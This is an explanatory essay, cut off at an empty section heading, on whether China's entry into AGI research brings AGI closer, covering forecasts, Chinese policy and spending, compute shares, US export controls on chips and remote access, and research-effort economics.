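# Whether China's entry into AGI research would shorten expected timelines to artificial general intelligence

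## The question and its background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Organisations in the United States and allied countries did most of the early work towards it, and China had a small part. China entered AGI research later, when its companies and state programmes became large investors in general-purpose AI. The question is whether its entry brings the arrival of AGI closer, delays it or makes no difference. An earlier arrival is not necessarily better, and some of the forecasters who expect AGI soonest also want its developers to slow down.

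### Terms

Researchers do not agree on what counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems from 0 to 100% using the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it derives general relativity by itself. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a stricter standard, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against nearly all such definitions on the grounds that human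 cognition is not general in any deep sense, so matching it cannot make a machine general. This is a fair criticism of the term, but it matters less for forecasting dates, which requires only a fixed definition.

Some forecasts do not define AGI at all. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that without a definition, it is unclear how anyone would score the prediction a year later. Wording can also shift forecasts by decades. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts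 cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. Forecasters usually summarize it by its median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median leaves out a lot of information. For example, an event can make very early arrival more likely but barely change the median.

The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time, whoever built them. The first AGI will be a frontier system, so a stronger Chinese model affects when AGI arrives only if it becomes the frontier or changes how other frontier systems develop.

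Two inputs push the frontier forward. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute yield a more capable model. AI Futures Project combines them into one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, software efficiency doubles, and a developer can do with its existing chips what would earlier have taken twice as many. In AI Futures Project's model, each tenfold rise in effective compute adds a constant number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that pools many benchmarks. The group itself warns that a single number for training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. The formula still helps to show why a new entrant's contributions differ in reach, since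 a method published in China can raise software efficiency for everyone, while chips in a Chinese data centre add to the compute of whoever controls them.

### How far away AGI is thought to be

Forecasts from 2026 run from the late 2020s to about 2050. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They were influenced most by an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the American company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did. They also expect an earlier milestone in 2027, an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than its whole human research staff. The blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction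 of this update but puts the chance of that milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Hassabis now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026); in December 2025 he said five to ten years. The AI Impacts respondents gave 2042, but they answered in December 2024. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has a median of 2050. Its definition, according to Lee, is AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. There is some reason to discount the later forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had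 also underestimated it.

A six-month shift would be about a quarter of the time remaining if AGI comes at the end of 2028, but about 2% of it if AGI comes in 2050. Forecasters also routinely revise their dates by more than six months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an automated coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months. Revisions of that size would hide an effect of a few months from China, so one has to work out the effect from the ways in which China could affect the research, rather than from changes in the forecasts.

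### Compared with what

Claiming that China brings AGI closer means comparing the actual world with one that nobody can observe. Forecasters often answer a different question, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses elections to explain the difference. Someone who asks whether the economy will shrink if the Democrats win normally wants to know what their victory would cause. A conditional forecast gives only what to expect in worlds where they win, which may differ from the others in many ways besides who won.

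Cheaper chips and openly published methods would strengthen Chinese models and also speed up everyone else. A forecaster could then rightly expect early AGI in worlds with strong Chinese laboratories, even if those laboratories had contributed nothing to it.

The answer also depends on which China one has in mind. People who appear to disagree about "China's effect" may be picturing different cases:

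- China absent, a world in which the country stayed a marginal investor in general-purpose AI. Its researchers would still exist in that world, and some would presumably have worked in American laboratories, so removing the Chinese laboratories does not remove everything their staff would have done.
- China as it is, with several companies competing and the state supporting them. In August 2026 AI Futures Project guessed that China had about 12% of compute, and put its models about seven months behind the best American ones.
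- China with a centralised crash programme, in which the government merges the companies' projects and puts chips for them ahead of other uses.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures group published in 2025, describes China starting such a programme by mid-2026, under the heading "China Wakes Up". When the group graded its predictions in August, it concluded that this had not happened. Its members said they were not China specialists but thought they would probably have heard of one.

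The effect of China's entry is the difference between the expected date of AGI without Chinese research and with it at its current level. If the median date is 2031 without China and 2030 with it, entry has brought AGI forward by a year. The additional effect of a crash programme is a separate question, and a modest effect so far would not show that a crash programme's effect would also be modest.

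### Two ways to change the date

AGI arrives when the first team anywhere builds it. Write C for the date on which a Chinese team would succeed and R for the date on which the first team elsewhere would. Then:

date of AGI = the earlier of C and R

Without Chinese entry, a team elsewhere would build the first AGI on some date R₀. Chinese entry can change that date in only two ways. A Chinese team could build AGI before R₀, or China's presence could speed up or slow down the leading team elsewhere, moving that team's date from R₀ to R. If neither happens, the date stays the same however much Chinese laboratories spend.

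Suppose that American developers would reach AGI in June 2030 without China, and that a Chinese laboratory is on course to reach it in January 2031. The laboratory's presence alone does not change when AGI first arrives. If the Americans borrow a Chinese method that saves them four months, AGI arrives in February 2030, and China has shortened the timeline without reaching AGI first. If the rivalry delays the Americans by two months, because they lose researchers or suppliers, AGI arrives in August 2030. Now suppose that the American developers would prefer to slow down and finish in 2032. Without China, AGI would arrive then, but if the Chinese laboratory keeps working at full speed, it arrives in January 2031.

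The date when each team would reach AGI is uncertain, so a trailing team has some chance of getting there first even if its expected date is later. That chance makes the expected date of AGI earlier. Adding a second team cannot delay AGI unless it slows the first team down. China's entry could either speed up or slow down the leading team, and most of the disagreement is about this effect.

The possible mechanisms are these:

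- Chinese researchers and compute add to the world's research effort, though some of the addition is duplication, meaning work spent finding what another team has found or is about to find.
- A Chinese team may reach AGI first, which depends on its lag (the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and the first Chinese model reaching it) and on whether it can overtake as well as catch up.
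- Developers elsewhere may gain from Chinese papers and from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run; economists call such an unpaid gain a spillover.
- American companies may spend more, and American officials may ease rules or fund research, because they fear losing to China.
- Export controls, the American and allied rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, may combine with a wider separation of the two countries' research and markets, or decoupling, to slow work on both sides.
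- Fear of Chinese progress may make Americans less willing to accept pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development.

### The argument in 2009

People were asking whether China might build AGI first long before large language models existed, when the field was still tiny. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an overview hosted by Temple University, says that "human-level AI" was becoming "less taboo (though still far from popular)" as a topic in the mid-2000s.

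One of the few funded AGI projects was the China Brain Project at Xiamen University. It had 10.5 million RMB for 2008 to 2011, about 1.5 million dollars at the exchange rate of the time. *the china brain project and the future of industry* (2009), a blog post that quotes the project's own description, gives its size as 20 people. *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to use special hardware to rapidly evolve between 10,000 and 50,000 small neural networks, each with its own function. The team would load these one by one into an ordinary PC or a supercomputer, and human "brain architects" would design the connections between them. The finished brain would have thousands of pattern detectors and control hundreds of behaviours of a two-legged robot.

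Ben Goertzel, an American AGI researcher and a co-author of that report, spent four weeks in China in the summer of 2009. He then wrote a blog post, *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009), in which his answer was a heavily qualified yes. He listed China's advantages as a growing economy, long working hours, strong teaching in mathematics and algorithms, and cheap educated labour. The central government could also move large resources quickly once it decided that a technology mattered. And China had never been through an "AI winter", the collapse of funding and reputation that had made American agencies wary of the subject.

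Goertzel also saw obstacles in China's narrow university disciplines, its lack of experience in managing complex software projects, and workplaces where junior people hesitated to criticise their seniors. Limits on travel and internet access cut researchers off from colleagues abroad. A reader who had run an outsourcing company in China was more pessimistic, replying that good programmers were hard to find and that creativity was a weakness. Goertzel answered that the AI students he had met shared plenty of ideas once they knew him well enough.

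He concluded that China could leapfrog other countries if it attracted enough foreign AGI experts, who would bring ideas and also the habits of interdisciplinary teaching and flat research groups. He thought they might stay away because of low salaries by international standards, a lack of jobs for spouses, a political system that some found off-putting, and fear of damage to their careers. He predicted that if China failed to take the lead, it would be because it had failed to recruit and keep such people. He was not very worried about a Chinese lead, partly because he and his Xiamen colleagues meant to release their code to everyone.

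Goertzel's list does not include computing power. He expected AGI to come from a designed system that combined his own OpenCog software for reasoning with evolved neural networks for perception and movement. That kind of project was limited by the small number of people with the right ideas. Today's leading developers train large general models with enormous amounts of computing power, and a similar list written now would put access to advanced chips near the top. Some of his other points hold up better, including the state's ability to concentrate resources and the disadvantages of isolation.

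His colleagues at the time doubted that more money would speed up progress much. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) asked 21 participants at a 2009 AGI conference how funding of 100 billion dollars a year would change the dates of several milestones, and most expected no large benefit. Several thought it would slow the field by turning researchers into administrators or crushing dissenting approaches, and many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. On that view, a rich new entrant would make little difference to timelines. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel noted that the respondents had no financial motive to play down the value of funding. But the group was small, and few of them foresaw a method in which spending on chips would increase capability so directly.

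China had a small part in AGI research in 2020. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 active AGI projects, almost half of them in the United States and five in China, with another six operating in both countries. They searched mainly in English and may well have missed some. They found no large government project anywhere, and inferred that no government was then aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. China had a state AI "megaproject", but it spread about 300 million dollars over dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, and in spring 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo explicitly stressed developing AGI.

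## What China has put into AGI research

### What the government is aiming for

China's top leaders first used the term "AGI" in the Politburo's 2023 statement, and people still disagree about what they meant. The Chinese phrase, 通用人工智能, can mean either AI with human-level intelligence or "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many kinds of task. The second meaning would cover the chatbots that already existed at the time.

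In early 2025 ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a "believer", who thinks that China is racing to AGI, and a "skeptic". The believer first cites the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The skeptic replies that officials in those years mostly wanted narrow applications such as facial recognition, surveillance and self-driving cars. A couple of months after the Politburo's 2023 statement, an article in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and explained the phrase it had used as the opposite of specialised AI. Party media often clarify big announcements in this way, so the article counts for more than an ordinary opinion piece. But in February 2025 the same newspaper published an article by Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, that described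 a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI".

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think that the argument over translation is a distraction. They told Mercy Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase. This is good evidence of what Chinese researchers mean but weaker evidence of what the Politburo means, because English speakers also use "AGI" for anything from a versatile chatbot to a superintelligence. In its survey of Chinese research, CSET avoids the term because it is ambiguous and looks for work on "general AI", which it takes to include machine learning, brain-inspired systems and brain-computer interfaces.

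The government's spending is probably a better guide to its aims than its vocabulary. After the 2023 statement, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own AGI initiatives and pooled computing power and data for them, but the details were largely about healthcare, government services and city management.

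The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 brought its founder, Liang Wenfeng, meetings with Premier Li Qiang and with Xi, but did not obviously change policy. That year's government work report promised more of the "AI+" programme, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, and mentioned AI-enabled phones and computers. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", though the believer in ChinaTalk's debate dismisses his statement as diplomacy. Still, officials have been willing to hold developers back. Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not offer it to the public until months later, after regulators had written their rules and licensed it.

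The sums are large but spread over many things. In January 2025 the Bank of China, a state bank, announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. This includes loans, bonds, leasing and insurance as well as equity, so companies will have to repay much of it. It covers chips, data and algorithms, but also robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. The bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority, and these could serve AGI developers. The third round of the state's semiconductor "Big Fund" came to $47 billion, which would make sense for economic or military reasons even if the government had no interest in AGI.

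ChinaTalk judged that the skeptic had the better case on government policy, but said it would reconsider if the state or major investors began to centralise resources and changed their tone. There is little sign that the state did so in 2026. AI Futures Project had seen no crash programme by August. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Beijing's policy focus and industry constraints together push Chinese developers to compete on things other than the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, wrote in late November that China still cares more about practical applications than about pursuing AGI. A secret programme is possible, but one that needed tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place would be hard to hide.

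The government's intentions affect the date of AGI less than people often assume. A subsidised chip factory adds to the compute available for AGI research even if the officials who paid for it only wanted better industrial robots. Their beliefs matter more for future decisions, because a government that doubts AGI is near has little reason to move chips from its other projects to one laboratory.

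### What the companies want and spend

Several company founders are much more explicit about AGI than the government. Liang has said that AGI is DeepSeek's destination. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), has talked about planning for AGI based on large models and about leading the world. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, calls AGI his company's ultimate goal. He argues that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do the work would create the largest industry in the world. He defines AGI loosely, as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities.

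Other executives disagree. Robin Li of Baidu has said that the best current AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, has backed away from building foundation models. Founders also have reasons to talk about AGI that are unrelated to their research plans, such as recruiting staff and raising money, so it is worth checking what they have spent.

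DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which still funded all its work in early 2025. In June 2026 DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University, raised about $410 million in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Blacklists Tencent-Backed AI Startup as Tech Curbs Deepen* (2025). Investors valued it at close to $3 billion that year. In January 2026 Zhipu and fellow start-up MiniMax raised a combined total of over $1 billion by selling shares in Hong Kong, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. By June Zhipu was planning a second listing, in mainland China, and meant to use the proceeds for AGI.

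ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is harder to measure because it rents much of its computing power, so that part of the investment appears in other companies' accounts. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that Bridge Data Centres, whose clients in Malaysia include ByteDance, was seeking a $6.6 billion loan. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) reports that DayOne, a Singaporean operator, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters took to be ByteDance.

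The table lists these sums alongside American ones. The figures cover different kinds of money and different periods, so adding them up would be a mistake.

| Company | Kind of money | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Funding from its parent company | Undisclosed | ChinaTalk |
| Moonshot | Investment by Alibaba | $1 billion | ChinaTalk |
| Zhipu | Funding round, December 2024 | About $410 million | Bloomberg |
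| Zhipu and MiniMax | Hong Kong share sales, January 2026 | Over $1 billion together | The Decoder |
| ByteDance | Loan sought by one of its landlords, 2026 | $6.6 billion, shared with other clients | The Straits Times |
| Alibaba | Cloud and AI hardware over three years from 2025 | $52.4 billion, or $17.5 billion a year | ChinaTalk |
| OpenAI | Investment by Microsoft, to early 2025 | $14 billion | ChinaTalk |
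| Google | Capital spending, 2024 | $52.6 billion | ChinaTalk |
| Microsoft | Capital spending, 2024 | $75.6 billion | ChinaTalk |
| Amazon | Capital spending, 2024 | $77.8 billion | ChinaTalk |

Alibaba's plan was the largest investment in AI infrastructure by any private Chinese company to that point, and it exceeded the company's total capital spending over the previous ten years. The planned spending per year is less than a quarter of what Amazon spent in 2024, and American spending has risen a great deal since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

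The gap in private investment is even wider. *US vs China*, an anonymous web page, reproduces figures from Stanford University's AI Index that put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This ratio probably exaggerates the difference in research effort. Private investment excludes state money, which is a bigger share of the total in China. Chinese salaries are also much lower, so a dollar hires more researchers there, although it doesn't buy more Nvidia chips.

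China also divides its smaller total among more developers. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. He regards this as a strength, because one company's failure would not take China out of the competition. But the division also leaves no single Chinese developer with anything close to the national total for one large training run.

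### China's share of the world's chips

The Decoder reports that Chinese AI executives at a Beijing conference in January 2026 said American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times the size of China's. They said the shortage forced them to put their resources into current projects. China's share is larger in estimates based on hardware data. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15%, by Epoch AI's count. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch's data on who owns chips, puts China's share at about 11%, and AI Futures Project guesses 12%.

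The 15% figure is based on where the chips are located, and the 11% figure on who owns them. Neither includes a chip in Malaysia that a Beijing laboratory rents from a Malaysian company, so China's share of compute use may be higher than both. However, the 11% figure is a share of electrical power, and Chinese chips do less computation per watt, so China's share of computation may be lower than 11%.

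Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a common unit. A Chinese share of 11 to 15% would be about 1.9 to 2.6 million H100s. The world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a country must more than triple its compute every year to keep its share. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise slightly, to about 15% by 2031. The five largest American cloud companies raised their combined share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

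These are national totals, and the companies trying to build AGI use only part of them. Epoch points out that even in the United States, the top laboratories are not using a lot of the country's AI compute. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate thinks the problem is worse in China. By one estimate the country added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they went to many small data centres that often stood partly idle. The skeptic concludes that Chinese investors have enough chips but do not believe in AGI. The believer answers that Chinese companies would build large clusters if they could buy the best chips.

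Events since then support the believer on this point. The executives in Beijing named chips as a main obstacle. Chinese companies have also gone to great trouble to rent advanced chips abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic chips were good enough and only enthusiasm was missing.

### How the export controls developed

China's shortage of advanced chips is largely the result of American export controls. These began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and make advanced semiconductors. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023) gives their purpose as protecting national security and foreign policy interests. A year later BIS tightened the rules, citing China's military modernisation (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions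 on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). In December 2024 it added measures against China's own production of advanced chips (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put Zhipu on the Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to the company. Zhipu said this would not substantially affect its business. That month the administration also published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set limits for many countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Washington has since allowed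 Nvidia to sell limited numbers of its H200 chip to China under licence, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

Throughout this period, the controls covered shipments of chips but left a large gap, because a company in Beijing could still rent time on a chip over the internet. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, but did not expressly include computing services. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies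 dominate the region's rental market.

An unknown number of chips also reach China through smuggling. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed denies it.

### The November 2026 rule on renting

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close the rental gap, and it took effect three days later. The Commerce Department said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

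The main provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), operators need a licence to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. Reuters, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, puts that at roughly 750 H100s. This is less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster, so a Chinese developer could still run experiments below the threshold but could not train a flagship model. The rule also covers chips already installed and access through middlemen. A second provision requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with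 exceptions for some American companies.

The rule has not yet taken full effect. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule's legal basis is also unsettled. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it this authority. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule had banned such rentals all along. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If the bill became law, it would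 give the policy a firmer legal basis.

Markets reacted before any licence decision. Operators that had built for Chinese tenants tried to sell their spare capacity to American buyers. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell by 7% in about a month, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* in The Business Times. It was still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier. Banks delayed or dropped loans to data centres with Chinese customers.

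The clearest reported case among Chinese developers is Zhipu, which had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The chip rule is a reason to expect further delay, but it cannot explain much of what had already happened, because it was only a week old when Reuters published its report. Reuters' source blamed the delay so far partly on American companies' defences against distillation. Some coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, attributes the whole delay to reduced access to advanced chips.

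Moonshot may have more to lose, because it rents the compute for its training and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months, and a person with knowledge of its operations said that this could become a year or longer if it lost all access abroad. The person expected its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027, and said that chips available in China could not replace the lost compute. Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. These worst-case estimates come from unnamed people, and a company hoping for licences has some reason to publicise its difficulties, but the estimates are consistent with what outside analysts expect. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that limits on remote access would have a major impact on pretraining, the large first stage that gives a model its basic capabilities, and that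 he expected the gap with American models to widen in the near term.

### Huawei as the alternative

How badly a cut-off would hurt depends largely on Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Huawei chip can do 2 petaflops (2 million billion operations a second) of the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use heavily, while the Nvidia chip can do 35 on dense workloads and 50 when running finished models. The Ascend also has half as much memory and moves data in and out of it about a fifth as fast.

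On these figures, 17 or 18 Ascend chips would match one Rubin in raw arithmetic. China can make up part of the difference by linking more chips and using more electricity, and it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But American controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make, so extra electricity helps only as long as China has chips to use it. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, makes this argument against the common claim that abundant electricity will let China win.

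Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, a model it released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around Ascend processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs near the performance of leading Western developers. A cluster that fails often during a run of several months wastes much of its theoretical computing power, so counting chips alone would overstate what Huawei can supply.

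Chan expects the move to domestic hardware to make China's AI industry less vulnerable over time. The controls could therefore reduce Chinese compute in the next year or two but increase Chinese chip production later. The early loss is nearly all that matters if AGI is two years away, but the later gain could outweigh it if AGI is twenty years away.

### Researchers

Chinese laboratories are small by American standards. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, according to Qian, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. DeepSeek's plan to double its departments would bring it to about a tenth of Anthropic's 2025 size.

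China trains many more AI researchers than these numbers suggest, and a lot of them work in the United States. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in America in 2025. She also cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them still were.

This finding is evidence against the idea that China's laboratories grew by drawing researchers away from American ones. At most 13 of the 100 went to China, and some of those 13 may have gone to other countries. Limited compute may deter researchers as much as the pay does, since those in Chinese laboratories have fewer chips for testing new ideas.

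The study followed people who had already settled in America, so it left out students who finished their degrees in China and stayed there. The period it covered also ended before the expansion of 2026. A few departures can also matter out of proportion to their number. Yang Zhilin returned from the United States and now leads Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, is now Tencent's chief AI scientist. Experienced people like them know which methods worked, which their new colleagues would otherwise have had to find out by experiment.

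### How much of the effort is new

A researcher who leaves a laboratory in California for one in Beijing adds to China's research without increasing the world's total, which may shrink if she has fewer chips there.

Most of the people in Chinese laboratories seem to be new to AGI research. They came mainly from Chinese universities and from other work. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan's main business is delivering meals. A programmer who moves from a delivery app to a language model is an addition to AGI research even though the world has no more programmers than before. The harder cases are those who would have emigrated if China had offered them nothing. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Chinese laboratories employ 1,000 researchers and that 200 of them would otherwise have joined American ones. The net addition is then 800 people. If those 200 would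 have been twice as productive with American chips, it falls to the equivalent of 600:

1,000 − (2 × 200) = 600

The number of researchers in Chinese laboratories who would otherwise have emigrated is unknown, but it is probably not trivial, because a large share of America's top researchers came from China. The laboratories' headcount is therefore an upper limit on how many researchers they add to the world's total, and the true figure may be well below it.

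Much of the money is probably new too. Alibaba's three-year plan exceeds its spending over the previous decade, so it cannot all be existing spending relabeled, although one of ChinaTalk's readers doubted the company's public figures. Some of the Bank of China's trillion yuan is less certain to be new, since a bank can describe a loan to a robotics company as AI support even if it would have lent the money anyway. State funds for chips could have gone to other industries instead, so they count as new money when estimating when AGI will arrive.

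Whether China's use of chips leaves fewer for American laboratories depends on who made them. American laboratories do not use Huawei's processors, so an Ascend chip in a Chinese data centre takes nothing away from them. But the same factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips for everyone and cannot quickly make more, so in the short run, when Moonshot rents a B300 in Malaysia, another customer has to go without one. When Chinese tenants had to withdraw in November 2026, their landlords offered the capacity to American buyers within days. Over several years the supply is less fixed. Chinese demand gave lenders a reason to finance data centres in Southeast Asia and gave Nvidia's suppliers a reason to expand, and those buildings and production lines will remain even if the Chinese customers leave.

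## How much extra research effort speeds progress

If Chinese laboratories add a fifth to the world's AI research effort, research will speed up by less than a fifth. Some of the new work will repeat what other teams are doing, and the remaining problems may be harder than the ones researchers have already solved. Economists have a standard equation that covers both effects. With a few assumptions, it gives a rough estimate of how many months sooner AGI would arrive.

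### The equation

The equation comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier economic models implied that an economy with more researchers would keep growing faster, and Jones argued that the historical record contradicted them. Leaving out a constant that makes no difference here, his version is:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^φ

For AI, A is the quality of the methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the software efficiency in the formula for effective compute. E is research effort, which includes both researchers and the chips they use for experiments. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which methods improve.

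The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress 41% faster. If λ is 0, extra effort does not speed up progress.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is above 0, old ideas help researchers find new ones. When it is below 0, researchers have already made the easy discoveries, so each further one takes more work. As long as φ is below 1, a fixed research effort produces slower and slower percentage growth, so keeping the rate steady takes more and more effort.

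*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more research effort in every industry it examined. In its best-known example, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In Jones's model, a one-off increase in the number of researchers doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Technology is better at each later date than it would otherwise have been, but the lead doesn't keep growing in percentage terms. A steady Chinese contribution would therefore bring AGI forward by a limited amount that depends on how fast everyone else's effort is growing.

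### Estimates of λ

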